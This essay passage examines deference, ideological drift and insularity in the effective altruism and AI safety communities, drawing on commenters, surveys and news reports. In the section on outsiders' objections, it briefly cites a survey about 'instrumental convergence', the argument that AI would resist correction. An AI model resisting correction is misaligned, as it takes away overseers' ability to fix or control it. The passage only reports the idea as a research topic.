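Some deference is sensible. In a 2017 essay, the doctor Gregory Lewis argued that people should usually give their own opinion no more weight than that of anyone equally well informed. Yudkowsky argued in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book from the same year, that this kind of modesty goes wrong where experts have bad incentives, and that outsiders can sometimes tell when that has happened. Early believers in AI risk needed Yudkowsky's argument because most machine learning experts disagreed with them. Someone who joins today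 and simply trusts Yudkowsky is deferring as Lewis advised, but to a much smaller set of experts.

Deference becomes dangerous when people count the same opinion more than once. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of judging a question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. That falls to 68 per cent if everyone adopts the majority view of the same five people, even though all 101 then agree. Some effective altruists guard against this by stating separately what they would think if they didn't know anyone else's opinion.

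It is unclear whether the community defers more than others do. Nobody has measured the difference, and two commenters on hbesceli's essay had different impressions. One, ranking the groups they knew best, thought that environmentalists and academics deferred more than effective altruists, and that LessWrong users deferred slightly less. The other, who had nine years in physics and materials science, disagreed about academics because a scientific paper has to cite evidence and not just opinion.

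Long reading may also reduce deference, because people who have worked through the whole argument can find the step they doubt instead of having to trust whoever coined the slogan. Reardon makes a similar point. He argues that as AI safety became a profession, organisations began hiring people who accepted the conclusion and didn't need the reasoning, and that many people in the field now can't explain the central worry well. He wants newcomers to get the whole picture from the beginning and build their own, and he admires colleagues who "believe in the tools more than the conclusions".

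### Is effective altruism an ideology?

hbesceli worries that effective altruism has stopped being an open question. In a 2022 Twitter poll that hbesceli cites, 70 per cent of respondents said yes when asked whether it was an ideology. Vaughan, who had written the fidelity essay for CEA, made a similar criticism on Twitter that year. The poll is weak evidence, because people chose whether to answer it, "ideology" can mean little more than a shared set of ideas, and a single poll can't show a change.

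In the essay, hbesceli blames CEA's pursuit of growth, because people who already agree are the easiest to recruit. CEA has run a contest for criticism of the movement and admits people to conferences based on their principles rather than their choice of cause, but hbesceli regards these measures as patches. hbesceli wants CEA to ask first whether the movement lives up to its principles, and to tell people about its failings as well as its successes.

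Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's work on growth, replied that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone", and that CEA needs some measure, even an imperfect one, of whether people act. Tristan Katz, a community member in Switzerland, compared organisers to science teachers, who explain how a cell works while encouraging students to question things. When asked whether the movement's answers deserved that much confidence, Katz suggested that economics or conservation biology might be a better comparison. Arepo thought even that was too generous to the arguments about AI, which many economists dispute. Another commenter pointed to the movement's 2024 survey, in which overall satisfaction was stable but people who had joined earlier were less satisfied.

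A teacher can invite questions and still steer students, as hbesceli's account of judging local groups by their members' careers suggests. But that pressure came from recruitment targets rather than fidelity norms, and an organiser with a quota could apply it just as well with a leaflet as with a two-month course.

### When outsiders object

Members who hear an objection often suspect that the critic hasn't read enough, and sometimes they are right. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the reasoning behind the claim that AI would resist correction. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This could be because objections come from ignorance, but people who find a subject unconvincing also tend not to read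 about it. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to explain the ideas to sceptics and see how many changed their minds.

According to Krueger, unsupported claims on LessWrong have led some established researchers outside the community to conclude that the site's users are at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little but feel very sure.

The field has changed a great deal since 2014, which suggests that its members have learned from at least some objections. Most of its research is now experimental. Hubinger said in the 2024 interviews that the best work had become empirical, though he defends MIRI's early theoretical work on the ground that there were no capable models to test. New models probably contributed more to this shift than critics did. But *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes AI safety as having also expanded into technical governance and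 the safety of whole systems in response to complaints that it was ideologically uniform and neglected AI's effects on society.

### Other causes of insularity

Much of the field works in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where people would mix socially regardless of what they had read. US federal agencies fund little alignment research, so nonprofits turn to donors who already worry about AI risk, most of whom have ties to effective altruism. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies four ways the field spreads its ideas: online community-building (forums and career advice), forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Prize competitions can draw people towards a shared view of the problem without requiring them to read half a million words first.

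Companies also make research less open to outsiders, but for commercial reasons. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff checking research papers for anything unflattering, which discouraged people from starting projects they might not be able to publish.

Rejection also contributed to the community's insularity. The commenter who wanted more contact with academia described the field's habits as "essentially a trauma response" to twenty years of being ignored by established scientists. People whose work is turned away by journals need somewhere else to discuss it, and their own forum is the obvious place. On this account, the preference for long private discussion was partly a result of isolation, though it probably then prolonged it.

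### The political cost

Transformer's April 2026 article argues that by working behind the scenes, the AI safety community left a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals are filling. Leading the Future, a pro-industry network of political committees, claims to have raised $140 million. The community's quiet approach also made people suspicious of it. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as close to Elizabeth Warren, while on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil". Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in the 2024 interviews that the field raised money, sought influence in companies and governments, and kept secrets, so outsiders could hardly tell its stated motives from a desire for power.

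Companies with so much at stake would have lobbied even if the community had spoken out earlier, and an early public campaign might have made them start sooner. There was also little public interest to capture before ChatGPT. One LessWrong commenter thought that focusing on technical work had probably been right at the time, because the early rationalists had so little political talent that they would have failed or made things worse.

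But people develop that talent by practising. A reader of Transformer's investigation argued that researchers who talk only to people who share their assumptions never learn to reach anyone else. The reader contrasted them with climate scientists, whose findings the public at least understands. Climate scientists had decades to explain their work, and people could see the weather for themselves. Still, the insider phrases in Coxon's thread suggest that the complaint has some merit.

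Leicht, who opposes building a popular movement, also sees a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else. He is wary of simplifying extinction risk for people who lack the background to contribute, and says those who try to simplify it are "just not that good at it". He offers this as a reason for caution, but it also supports having started earlier, when a clumsy explanation would have reached a few thousand people instead of many millions.
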